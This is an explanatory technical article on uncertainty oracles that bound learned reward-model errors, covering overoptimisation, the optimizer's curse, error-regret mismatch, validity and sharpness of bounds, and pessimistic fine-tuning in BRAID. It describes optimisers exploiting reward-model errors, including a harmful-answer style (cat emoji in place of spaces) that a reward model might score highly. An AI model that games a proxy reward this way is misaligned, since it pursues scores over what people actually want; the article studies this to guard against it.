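# Uncertainty oracles for learned reward functions: when an uncertainty estimate bounds the reward error out of distribution

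## Learned rewards and why their errors grow under optimisation

A reward model is a function that scores the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answers or the DNA sequences that a generative model proposes. Engineers fit it to a limited set of human ratings or laboratory measurements, then push the system towards high-scoring outputs. The scores are only a proxy for what people want and can be badly off for outputs unlike any in the data. One proposed remedy is an uncertainty oracle, a second function whose value at each output is, with high probability, at least as large as the reward model's error there. How useful such a function would be and how hard it is to obtain both depend on how learned rewards go wrong under optimisation.

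### Fitting a reward model to ratings or comparisons

Write x for an input to the reward model. In protein design x is an amino-acid sequence; for a chatbot it is a prompt together with a response. The true reward r(x) is the quantity one wants to maximise, and nobody observes it directly. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, take the simplest kind of evidence about it. Inputs come from a data distribution, p_off, and each arrives with a noisy scalar rating

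y = r(x) + ε,

where ε is random noise. The reward model r̂ is the function, out of some class such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, that minimises the sum of squared differences between r̂(x) and y over the dataset.

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these choices to rewards. In the notation of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the probability that the annotator prefers response i to response j is

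P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/β)),

where β > 0 sets the noise. Two responses of equal reward split the annotators evenly. A gap of β gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3β gives it 95 per cent. Fitting means choosing the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences of reward enter the formula, so comparisons leave r̂ free up to an added constant.

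When Aouad and colleagues generated 300,000 comparisons from this formula, with a large reward model in place of the annotators, 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

Rating noise is a property of the annotators or the instruments. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about r due to limited data, and either can be large while the other is small. If a thousand annotators split evenly between two answers, the labels are as noisy as possible, yet there is hardly any doubt that the answers are about equally good. For an answer in a style that no annotator ever saw, the doubt may be large even if annotators never contradict themselves. A reward model's output does not distinguish these cases, because equal scores give a predicted preference of 50 per cent in both. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the general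 point that a scalar reward model trained on the Bradley–Terry likelihood provides no uncertainty estimate.

### Optimising the score

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs (for a chatbot, one distribution per prompt). Optimisation starts from a pretrained model, whose output distribution p_pre is the reference distribution. This distribution need not resemble p_off. For example, a generative model may have learned from a vast collection of natural sequences, while a laboratory has measured only a small and unusual selection.

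The usual measure of how far a policy p has moved from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖p_pre) = E over x drawn from p of log(p(x)/p_pre(x)).

The divergence KL(p‖p_pre) is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when p produces something that p_pre never would. Standard RLHF maximises the expected score minus α times this divergence. The exact solution reweights the reference distribution p_pre, so that p(x) is proportional to p_pre(x)·exp(r̂(x)/α). A smaller α concentrates the policy more on the highest-scoring outputs.

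Best-of-N sampling is cruder and needs no training. It draws N outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional formula for its divergence from the reference model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at N = 1,000. Divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation across methods, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation.

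### The selection effect

A score r̂(x) is the true reward plus an error. An input can therefore rank highly because its true reward is high, because its error is large and positive, or both, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

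The same calculation extends to larger pools, with every candidate still worth exactly zero:

| Candidates N | KL divergence of best-of-N (nats) | Expected score of the winner | True reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 2.04 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 0 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its average error over the pool is zero in expectation, and its typical error is 1. Only the amount of selection increases, and the selected candidate's error grows with it.

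Suppose candidates do differ in quality, and their true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(error)) of a point of true reward. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. This is disappointing but harmless, since the true reward still rises with the score.

True reward can fall when the errors are uneven. Suppose 99 per cent of a reference model's outputs are well covered by ratings, all with true reward 0 and score errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 1 per cent lie where ratings are scarce, and have true reward −1 and score errors with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is unbiased everywhere, and its root-mean-square error over all outputs is only 0.14. Best-of-10 selects a poorly covered output about once in eighty tries. Best-of-10,000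 draws about a hundred poorly covered outputs, and the highest-scoring of these scores about 1.5, compared with about 0.4 for the best well-covered output. It therefore selects an output with true reward −1 more than 999 times in 1,000.

The errors of real reward models may be systematic rather than random. Systematic errors are worse, because drawing more candidates only finds more outputs that share the flaw. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may reward length itself, and its scores then keep rising with length after quality stops improving.

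### Low training error with high regret

Even if a reward model has low error on its training distribution, the policy that is optimal for it can have high regret. Lukas Fluri describes this failure, called error-regret mismatch, in a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Leon Lang and others. Regret here is the shortfall in true return against the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1.

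The setup fixes the environment, the true reward, the data distribution p_off, an error tolerance ε and a regret threshold L. The reward model may be any function whose average absolute error under p_off is at most a fraction ε of the reward's range. In this definition, p_off is safe if every policy that is optimal for any such reward model has regret below L.

Their main negative result is that p_off is unsafe if even one bad policy, with regret of at least L, reaches only inputs to which p_off assigns a total probability below ε. Suppose r̂ equals r everywhere except on the bad policy's inputs, where it gives the highest possible reward. The average error stays below ε because those inputs are so rare in the data, but the bad policy is now optimal for r̂. Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of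 every space are so rare in training that a high score for them would barely affect the training error. There are many such styles, which makes the problem worse. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share any inputs, then no data distribution is safe, because none can give enough weight to all of them at once.

Low training error does suffice under full coverage. If p_off gives positive probability to every input, some ε is small enough to make it safe. The authors' sufficient condition is

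ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range of J / range of r) · min p_off(x) · L,

where J is a policy's expected discounted return, γ is the discount factor and the minimum runs over all inputs. They also show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. The price is the minimum. With a million possible inputs, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so that a regret threshold of 0.1 demands an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward's range. Responses of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already number about 10⁴⁷. Coverage conditions that ask only how much likelier the policy makes an input than the data do are less demanding, though they bring assumptions of their own.

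A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri et al. prove that, with full coverage and a small enough ε, a regularised policy is guaranteed to have lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference is not already optimal for the regularised true objective. But they also prove that, for a fixed ε, RLHF data sampled from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one low-reward response that the policy makes sufficiently improbable. They expect language models to meet this condition, since they put most of their probability on a tiny share of all possible responses.

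These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low training error exists, but not whether gradient descent on real data would produce it. Fluri acknowledges this and adds that deep learning often does better than its worst case. The results do show that low average error alone does not guarantee a good policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still lists the question of when optimising a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

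### How large the effect is in practice

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held out, and on the rest they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N the curve

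R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

fitted well, α and β being constants of the fit here. By this formula the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The authors chose the formula on data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000. They ascribe the downturn mainly to failures outside the training distribution, on the ground that independent normal noise could not produce one. In their runs a KL penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

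The same pattern appears when a policy is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning and fits it to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues study a stylised model in which responses have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of them is relevant to any given prompt, and the designer has M comparisons and a divergence budget K. No policy can then gain more than

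σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the reference. The limit from the data has a simple source. A response that appears in no comparison has, as far as the data go, exactly average expected reward, so any gain must come from the at most 2M responses that do appear, and the best of n normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million thus raises the ceiling by a factor of roughly 1.4. Real reward models generalise between similar responses in ways that this model reduces to the single number p. Still, when the authors trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 noiseless comparisons, the square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in the peak gold reward. For their smallest reward model log M itself fitted about as well, which makes the slowness of the growth better established than its exact form.

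A divergence budget restrains the optimiser equally whether it moves towards inputs with thousands of ratings nearby or towards inputs with none. An error estimate for each input would distinguish between these cases. Uehara and colleagues propose subtracting such an estimate, ĝ(x), from the score before optimising. In the pool of 10,000 candidates above, subtracting four standard deviations of error from each score would lower the luckiest poorly covered output from about 1.5 to −2.5, while the best well-covered output would drop only to about zero and rank first. The standard deviations were given in that example, but in practice they have to be inferred from the same limited data that produced the errors. Could such an estimate stay above the error at the inputs that optimisation seeks out, and what would have to be true of the reward and the data for it to do so?

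## What the uncertainty-oracle assumption says

Uehara and colleagues assume that such an estimate exists and state what they need from it. Their method, BRAID, fine-tunes a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps) using a fixed dataset of rated designs, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let X_pre be the support of the pretrained model, that is, the set of inputs to which p_pre gives positive probability. An uncertainty oracle is a function ĝ, computed from the dataset, for which

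P( |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ ĝ(x) for all x in X_pre ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same inequality for SEIKO, a method that keeps collecting new ratings as it trains.

### The parts of the definition

The probability is over random draws of the dataset. Drawing new inputs from p_off, rating them and refitting would change r̂ and ĝ but not the true reward r. The assumption is that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the possible datasets, ĝ bounds the error at every point in X_pre. For any given dataset, the bound either holds or fails, and we cannot tell which from the data alone. If it fails, the definition does not limit how far the error can exceed ĝ.

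The inequality must hold for every x, even an input that p_off would produce once in a billion draws. The assumption therefore differs from low average error, which allows large errors where data are rare.

SEIKO refits its reward model after every round of ratings, so each round has its own r̂ and ĝ, and the definition applies to each round separately. If the definition holds with the same δ in each of K rounds, all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − Kδ. For 20 rounds at δ = 0.01, this guarantees a probability of only 80 per cent.

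The bound need only hold on X_pre. Most of the 20^B amino-acid sequences of length B are not workable proteins, but errors on those sequences do no harm because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that leaves X_pre, so the optimiser cannot reach them. The ratings may still miss large parts of X_pre, and the bound has to hold there too. Uehara and colleagues therefore use two penalties in BRAID. The KL penalty keeps designs valid, and ĝ discourages valid designs that are unlike any in the ratings.

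The restriction helps little for language models. They normally compute token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so every string of tokens has positive probability and X_pre contains them all. One would have to set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, or accept a bound that holds only on a smaller set and account separately for the chance that an output falls outside it.

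The absolute value combines two inequalities:

r̂(x) − r(x) ≤ ĝ(x) and r(x) − r̂(x) ≤ ĝ(x).

The first inequality limits overestimates. It gives r̂(x) − ĝ(x) ≤ r(x), so the pessimistic reward that BRAID optimises is a lower bound on the true reward. The second inequality limits underestimates and makes r̂(x) + ĝ(x) an upper bound. SEIKO optimises this upper bound so that new ratings are collected on designs that might be excellent. A pessimistic optimiser also needs the second inequality, but for fewer designs. Regret guarantees use it at the comparator, the good design against which regret is measured. There it implies r̂(x) − ĝ(x) ≥ r(x) − 2ĝ(x), so the comparator's pessimistic reward is at most 2ĝ(x) below its true reward.

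### One event for all inputs

The words "for all x" are inside the probability. Moving them outside gives a much weaker property, and averaging over inputs gives an even weaker one.

| Validity | What has probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Over datasets: the bound holds at every x at once |
| Pointwise | For each fixed x, over datasets: the bound holds at that x |
| Average | Over datasets and a new x drawn from p_off: the bound holds at that x |

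Uniform validity implies pointwise validity, which in turn implies average validity. Neither implication runs the other way.

In the earlier example, 1,000 candidates have true reward 0, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each interval r̂(x) ± 1.96 contains the true reward with probability 95 per cent, so the expected number of violations is 50, of which about 25 are scores that are too high. But best-of-1,000 sampling picks the candidate with the highest score, and that candidate's interval contains the true reward only if none of the 1,000 scores exceeds 1.96, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹.

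The average of 50 violations holds whether or not the candidates' errors are independent, but dependence changes how the violations cluster across datasets. If all 1,000 candidates had the same error, 95 per cent of datasets would produce no violations and 5 per cent would produce 1,000. The average would still be 50, and pointwise and uniform validity would coincide.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the trouble to what they call spurious correlation, which arises because the optimiser's choice and the errors depend on the same dataset. If an option were chosen before seeing the data, its error would average zero. The optimal policy is like such an option, since it depends on the problem and not on the dataset. The oracle's limit on overestimates must therefore hold uniformly, across all inputs the optimiser might choose. A pointwise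 limit on underestimates is enough for a single comparator input chosen beforehand.

The union bound is the standard way to get from pointwise to uniform validity. If each of N intervals fails with probability at most δ/N, all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and normal errors of known size, this widens the intervals only modestly. The multiplier of the standard deviation rises from 1.96 for one input to 4.06 for a thousand, 5.45 for a million, and about 14.7 for the 10⁴⁷ possible responses of ten tokens. The pointwise bound is harder to obtain. At an input unlike anything in the data, it requires a standard deviation and a reason to believe that the error is centred on zero, and the union bound provides neither.

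*Data-driven Error Estimation* (Krishnmamurthy, Lyubarskaja and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second dataset to bound the largest error in a family of estimates computed from the first. The first dataset already determines which estimate has the largest error, though we don't know which it is, so a pointwise bound computed from the fresh data holds for that estimate with probability 1 − δ. The maximum of the pointwise bounds over the whole family is at least as large, so it also covers the largest error, without a correction for the size of the family. For a reward model, the family would consist of the scores at all relevant inputs, and the method would need fresh data that bear on each of them, which are missing out of distribution. The paper also contrasts its uniform bounds with conformal prediction, whose usual guarantee is an average over new cases.

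### Validity, sharpness and calibration

In BRAID the true reward and the reward model's outputs both lie between 0 and 1, so the constant function ĝ(x) = 1 satisfies the definition for every true reward, every dataset and every δ. But it is useless as a penalty, because subtracting 1 from every score does not change their order. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy becomes proportional to p_pre(x)·exp((r̂(x) − 1)/α). The factor exp(−1/α) cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, which leaves the same policy that the reward model would have given without subtracting ĝ.

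Validity alone thus guarantees very little, and a useful oracle must also be sharp. Jin and colleagues look for a valid penalty small enough to give a tight guarantee. Suppose a well-covered output has a score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, so its pessimistic reward is 0.55, while a novel output has a score of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.8. An uncertainty of 0.2 for the novel output is valid and gives it a pessimistic reward of 0.7, so the optimiser prefers it. An uncertainty of 0.5 is also valid but lowers the pessimistic reward to 0.4, so the optimiser chooses the worse output. An oracle that equals 1 on everything novel keeps the optimiser close to the data. That may be the best one can do, but it gives up extrapolation, which might have been the reason for learning a reward.

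An estimate can also be sharp but invalid. If it is exactly one-tenth of the error at every input, it tracks the error perfectly but is invalid wherever the error is not zero. Multiplying it by ten makes it equal to the error. Most estimates are not proportional to the error, so a multiplier large enough for the worst input inflates the penalty at all the others. If an estimate is zero where the reward model is wrong, no multiplier can make it valid. A high correlation between estimated uncertainty and error is therefore evidence that the two rise and fall together, but it doesn't establish that the estimate has the right scale or holds in the worst cases.

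Uehara and colleagues call valid oracles "calibrated". The word has an older meaning in forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, intervals are calibrated at the 95 per cent level if they contain 95 per cent of outcomes over some population of cases. Suppose a reward model's intervals always contain the outcome on the most common 95 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. They are perfectly calibrated at that level, but every interval is wrong once a policy moves to the rarer inputs. The constant oracle, by contrast, is valid, but a forecaster would call it grossly overcautious. Forecasters also check intervals against observed ratings, which include noise, whereas an oracle bounds the distance to r itself.

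Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues use both senses of the word, and distinguish them, in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*. Their method, HAMBO, computes a lower bound on a given policy's performance, and the proof requires a valid error bound on a learned model of the environment. For large problems they use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. They acknowledge that its uncertainty may be invalid, so they multiply all its predicted standard deviations by a single factor, chosen to minimise the calibration error on held-out data. They note that this recalibration does not guarantee a valid error bound, although the resulting estimates were reliably conservative in their experiments. Because the held-out data come from the original offline dataset, fitting the factor to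 them can correct the average width of the intervals where data exist, but cannot show whether the intervals are too narrow elsewhere.

### Related assumptions in reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, made assumptions of this kind before the two fine-tuning papers. In their setting, an agent repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A model fitted to the record can therefore be wrong about the next state as well as the reward. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) penalises the reward by an estimate of the model's error, while *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state–action pairs into known and unknown ones. The assumptions differ mainly in which error they bound.

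| Assumption | Error that it bounds | Where, and with what probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty oracle (Uehara and colleagues) | Reward error | Every input in X_pre; 1 − δ |
| ξ-uncertainty quantifier (Jin and colleagues) | Bellman error: the error in the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows | Every state, action and step; 1 − ξ |
| Calibrated model (Rothfuss and colleagues) | Error in each coordinate of the predicted next state | Every state–action pair and coordinate; 1 − δ |
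| Admissible error estimator (Yu and colleagues) | Distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state | Every state–action pair; no probability stated |
| Unknown state–action detector (Kidambi and colleagues) | The same kind of distance, at most α | Every pair marked as known; a guarantee is part of the definition |

The definition of Jin and colleagues comes closest to the uncertainty oracle. Write B for the true Bellman operator, which adds the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, and B̂ for its estimate from the data. A ξ-uncertainty quantifier is a set of functions Γ_h, one for each step h, such that with probability at least 1 − ξ

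|(B̂_h V̂_{h+1})(s, a) − (B_h V̂_{h+1})(s, a)| ≤ Γ_h(s, a) for all s, a and h.

V̂_{h+1} is the estimated value from the next step onwards. It also depends on the data, so the bound must hold even though the same dataset is used again. If the problem has only one step, nothing follows it, so V̂ is zero. The Bellman error is then the error in the reward, and the definition becomes that of an uncertainty oracle over all inputs.

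MOPO's assumption does not reduce in this way. Its estimator u(s, a) bounds the error in the predicted next state, and MOPO subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, the theory permits λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because one mistaken transition can change all later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so even u = 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for one step. Both this theory and MOReL treat the reward as known, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out for MOReL before analysing a variant that also learns the reward. When a chatbot gives one response and receives one score, there is no next state to mispredict, so u = 0 satisfies the assumption however wrong the reward model is. Good results from transition-error estimates in robotics or simulated control are therefore only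 indirect evidence about reward uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis assumes an oracle that supplies u, while their implementation uses a heuristic based on the learned model's predicted variance.

HAMBO's assumption writes the bound as a product,

|μ_j(s, a) − f_j(s, a)| ≤ β(δ)·σ_j(s, a),

where f gives the true next state apart from noise, μ is its estimate and j runs over coordinates. The function σ determines where the model is more or less uncertain, and the single number β(δ) sets the scale for the desired confidence. Many constructions of reward oracles have the same form.

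Kidambi and colleagues need only a binary detector. It marks a state–action pair as known if it can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most α. It marks every other pair as unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate there. An agent that enters an unknown pair in the learned model goes to an absorbing state with a low reward. The detector may raise false alarms but must not miss an error larger than α, which is the binary form of validity. A detector that marks everything as unknown corresponds to the constant oracle. For rewards between 0 and 1, an uncertainty oracle ĝ yields a detector that marks x as known when ĝ(x) ≤ α, and a detector of reward error yields a coarse oracle equal to α on known inputs and 1 on unknown ones. However, the threshold discards information. Yu and colleagues observe that a graded penalty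 lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas a hard threshold ends the episode.

The idea of separating known from unknown inputs is older. Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework for learners whose own exploration affects which training examples they receive. For each input, the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and it should give that answer as rarely as possible. The accuracy requirement corresponds to validity, and the small number of refusals corresponds to sharpness. Unlike an oracle fitted once to a fixed dataset, the learner receives the correct answer after each refusal, so it learns from every one. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, point out a major limitation of the standard framework, which is that it covers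 only learners able to represent the environment without error. Uehara and colleagues make the corresponding assumption, realisability, when they say that one can construct a valid oracle for a well-specified reward model.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The definition needs to change for comparison data, because comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Let q be the prompt, a the response and b(q) this constant. For example, a reward model might score all answers to medical questions three points too high and all poems one point too low. Its absolute errors would be large, but it would still rank the responses to every prompt correctly. The constant also doesn't affect the choice of policy, because users supply the prompts, so b(q) shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

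The bound should therefore concern the advantage of a response over some reference. Let r(q, π_ref) be the average true reward of a reference policy's responses to q, and define r̂(q, π_ref) likewise. The uncertainty oracle then has to satisfy

P( |[r̂(q, a) − r̂(q, π_ref)] − [r(q, a) − r(q, π_ref)]| ≤ ĝ(q, a) for all q and a ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Any b(q) cancels within each bracket. If this bound holds and r̂(q, a) − r̂(q, π_ref) − ĝ(q, a) is positive, the response a has a higher true reward than the reference policy's average on that prompt.

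*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses an uncertainty term of this relative kind. It assumes that the reward is linear in a known feature vector φ(q, a) and measures uncertainty by the distance between φ(q, a) and a reference vector ν, with more weight on directions in which the compared pairs differed little. The reference vector is usually the average feature vector of a reference policy's responses over all prompts. With this choice, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, can add to the uncertainty of a single response, even though comparisons give no information about its coefficient in the reward and it cannot affect the choice between responses. Using a separate average for each prompt removes this contribution. A second version of the penalty, which compares a policy's average features with ν, also removes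 it because both averages are taken over the same prompts.

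## What the assumption guarantees for conservative optimisation

If an uncertainty oracle is valid, a policy that maximises the pessimistic reward r̂ − ĝ cannot achieve much less true reward than any policy whose outputs have low uncertainty. The proof uses each half of the assumption once.

### The basic bound

Define the value J of a policy p as its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and its pessimistic value Ĵ as the same quantity with r̂ − ĝ in place of r:

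J(p) = E_p[r] − α·KL(p‖p_pre)

Ĵ(p) = E_p[r̂ − ĝ] − α·KL(p‖p_pre)

E_p is the average over outputs drawn from p. Let p̂ be the policy that maximises Ĵ, and let π be any comparator. In their analysis of BRAID, Uehara and colleagues add and subtract the pessimistic values of both policies:

J(π) − J(p̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(p̂)] + [Ĵ(p̂) − J(p̂)].

Suppose ĝ is valid for the dataset at hand. Each bracket then has a simple bound:

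- J(π) − Ĵ(π) equals E_π[r − r̂ + ĝ], because the KL terms cancel. The limit on underestimates, r − r̂ ≤ ĝ, makes this at most 2E_π[ĝ].
- Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(p̂) is at most zero because p̂ maximises Ĵ. This step needs nothing from the oracle.
- Ĵ(p̂) − J(p̂) equals E_p̂[r̂ − r − ĝ]. The limit on overestimates, r̂ − r ≤ ĝ, makes this at most zero.

Adding the bounds gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparator π at once,

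J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2E_π[ĝ].

The limit on overestimates must hold wherever p̂ assigns probability, which is why the assumption covers all of X_pre. Sharpness matters only on the outputs of the comparator π, because the right-hand side averages ĝ over those outputs. The oracle can be far too cautious about outputs that π never produces without weakening the guarantee.

The factor of 2 is a worst case that applies when the reward model underestimates the reward of the comparator's outputs by the full amount ĝ. If r̂ is right on average over those outputs, the same proof gives the bound E_π[ĝ].

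The bound is easy to extend to two kinds of imperfection. If training stops at a policy whose pessimistic value is η below the maximum, the bound grows by η. If overestimates exceed ĝ by v(x) at some outputs, the bound grows by E_p̂[v], the average excess over the outputs that the optimiser chose. This average may be much larger than the average over typical outputs, because an excess raises r̂ − ĝ above the true reward and the optimiser favours outputs where r̂ − ĝ is high. It therefore selects for errors in ĝ, just as optimising r̂ alone selects for errors in r̂.

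### Three candidates

Set the KL penalty aside and suppose the optimiser must choose one of three candidates.

| Candidate | Score r̂ | Uncertainty ĝ | Pessimistic reward r̂ − ĝ | True reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The errors are 0.6, 0.05 and 0, so ĝ is valid for all three. A greedy optimiser, which maximises r̂ alone, selects A and gets a true reward of 0.3. The pessimistic optimiser selects B, the best candidate.

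The bound guarantees somewhat less than this. It allows a shortfall of 0.2 against B, which guarantees a true reward of at least 0.45. It allows only 0.1 against C, which guarantees at least 0.5. C is slightly worse than B but gives the better guarantee because its uncertainty is lower. The bound allows a shortfall of 1.3 against A, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Someone who does not know r cannot compute these guarantees, but can compute the chosen candidate's pessimistic reward, which is 0.6. Because the uncertainty estimate is valid, the candidate's true reward is at least that high.

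If ĝ(A) drops to 0.2, it is invalid because A's error is 0.6. A's pessimistic reward then rises to 0.7, so A is selected. The shortfall against B is 0.35, which exceeds the bound of 2ĝ(B) = 0.2. An audit of ĝ that covered only good, familiar candidates would miss the invalid estimate, because nothing about B has changed.

The optimiser can still choose well when the assumption is violated. If ĝ(A) is between 0.3 and 0.6, the oracle is invalid at A, but A's pessimistic reward stays below 0.6 and the optimiser still takes B. Validity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a good choice. Raising ĝ(A) to 1 does not change the choice, but raising ĝ(B) from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers B's pessimistic reward to 0.4, so the optimiser takes C instead.

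### BRAID and its two penalties

The maximiser of Ĵ reweights the pretrained distribution as before, now with r̂ − ĝ as the score:

p̂(x) is proportional to p_pre(x)·exp((r̂(x) − ĝ(x))/α).

A diffusion model cannot sample from this distribution directly, because p_pre(x) results from many random steps and has no formula one could evaluate. BRAID therefore treats generation as a sequence of decisions. The reward is r̂ − ĝ for the finished design, minus a penalty at every denoising step of α times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. Uehara and colleagues prove that the optimal policy generates finished designs with exactly the distribution p̂.

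Their argument works backwards from the finished design x₀. Set v₀ = r̂ − ĝ, and define the value of a partly denoised sample x_t by

exp(v_t(x_t)/α) = E_pre[exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) given x_t],

where the expectation is over the pretrained model's next step. The optimal step multiplies the pretrained step's probabilities by exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) and divides by exp(v_t(x_t)/α). Along a whole path the intermediate values cancel, leaving exp((r̂(x₀) − ĝ(x₀))/α) times a constant. In practice BRAID trains a neural network by passing gradients back through the denoising steps. The exact result assumes that the steps can take any form and that training finds the optimum.

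The proof of the basic bound shows why BRAID needs both penalties. The KL penalty keeps p̂ inside X_pre, the only place where the assumption makes ĝ valid. Without the ĝ penalty, the shortfall would include E_p̂[r̂ − r], the reward model's average overestimate of the outputs chosen for their high scores. The KL penalty doesn't usefully limit this overestimate when some of X_pre has no ratings.

To see both failures, let the pretrained model produce A, B and C with equal probability, and add an invalid design D that it never produces. D is a protein sequence that does not fold, so its true reward is 0. Its score is 0.95 and its uncertainty is 0.1, which is far too low, but the assumption does not cover D. With α = 0.1 the optimal policies are:

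| Penalties | A | B | C | D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Uncertainty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| KL only | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Both | 2% | 61% | 37% | 0% | 0.63 |

The pretrained model has an expected true reward of 0.52. Optimising with the KL penalty alone therefore does worse than no optimisation, even though every design it produces is valid.

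### Coverage of the comparator

The bound 2E_π[ĝ] depends on how uncertain the comparator's outputs are. Uehara and colleagues restate it in terms of the data distribution. An average is at most the root of the average square, so E_π[ĝ] ≤ (E_π[ĝ²])^½. To replace the average over π by one over p_off, weight each input by the density ratio π(x)/p_off(x), and then bound the ratio by its maximum

C_π = max of π(x)/p_off(x) over all x with p_off(x) > 0.

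The result is

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2√C_π · (E_off[ĝ²])^½.

To bound the expected true reward alone, without the KL terms in J, add α·KL(π‖p_pre) to the right-hand side. If the comparator π always produces a single design that has probability 10⁻⁹ under p_pre, the divergence is about 21, so at α = 0.001 the added term is only about 0.02.

In the restated bound, E_off[ĝ²] measures how well the ratings determine the reward on designs like those in the data, and C_π measures how strongly the comparator favours designs that are rare there. Separating these two factors can make the bound much looser. For example, if π always produces a design that makes up one in 10,000 of the data, √C_π is 100. A root-mean-square uncertainty of 0.01 over the data then gives a bound of 2, which is vacuous, even if ĝ at that design is small enough for the original bound to be useful.

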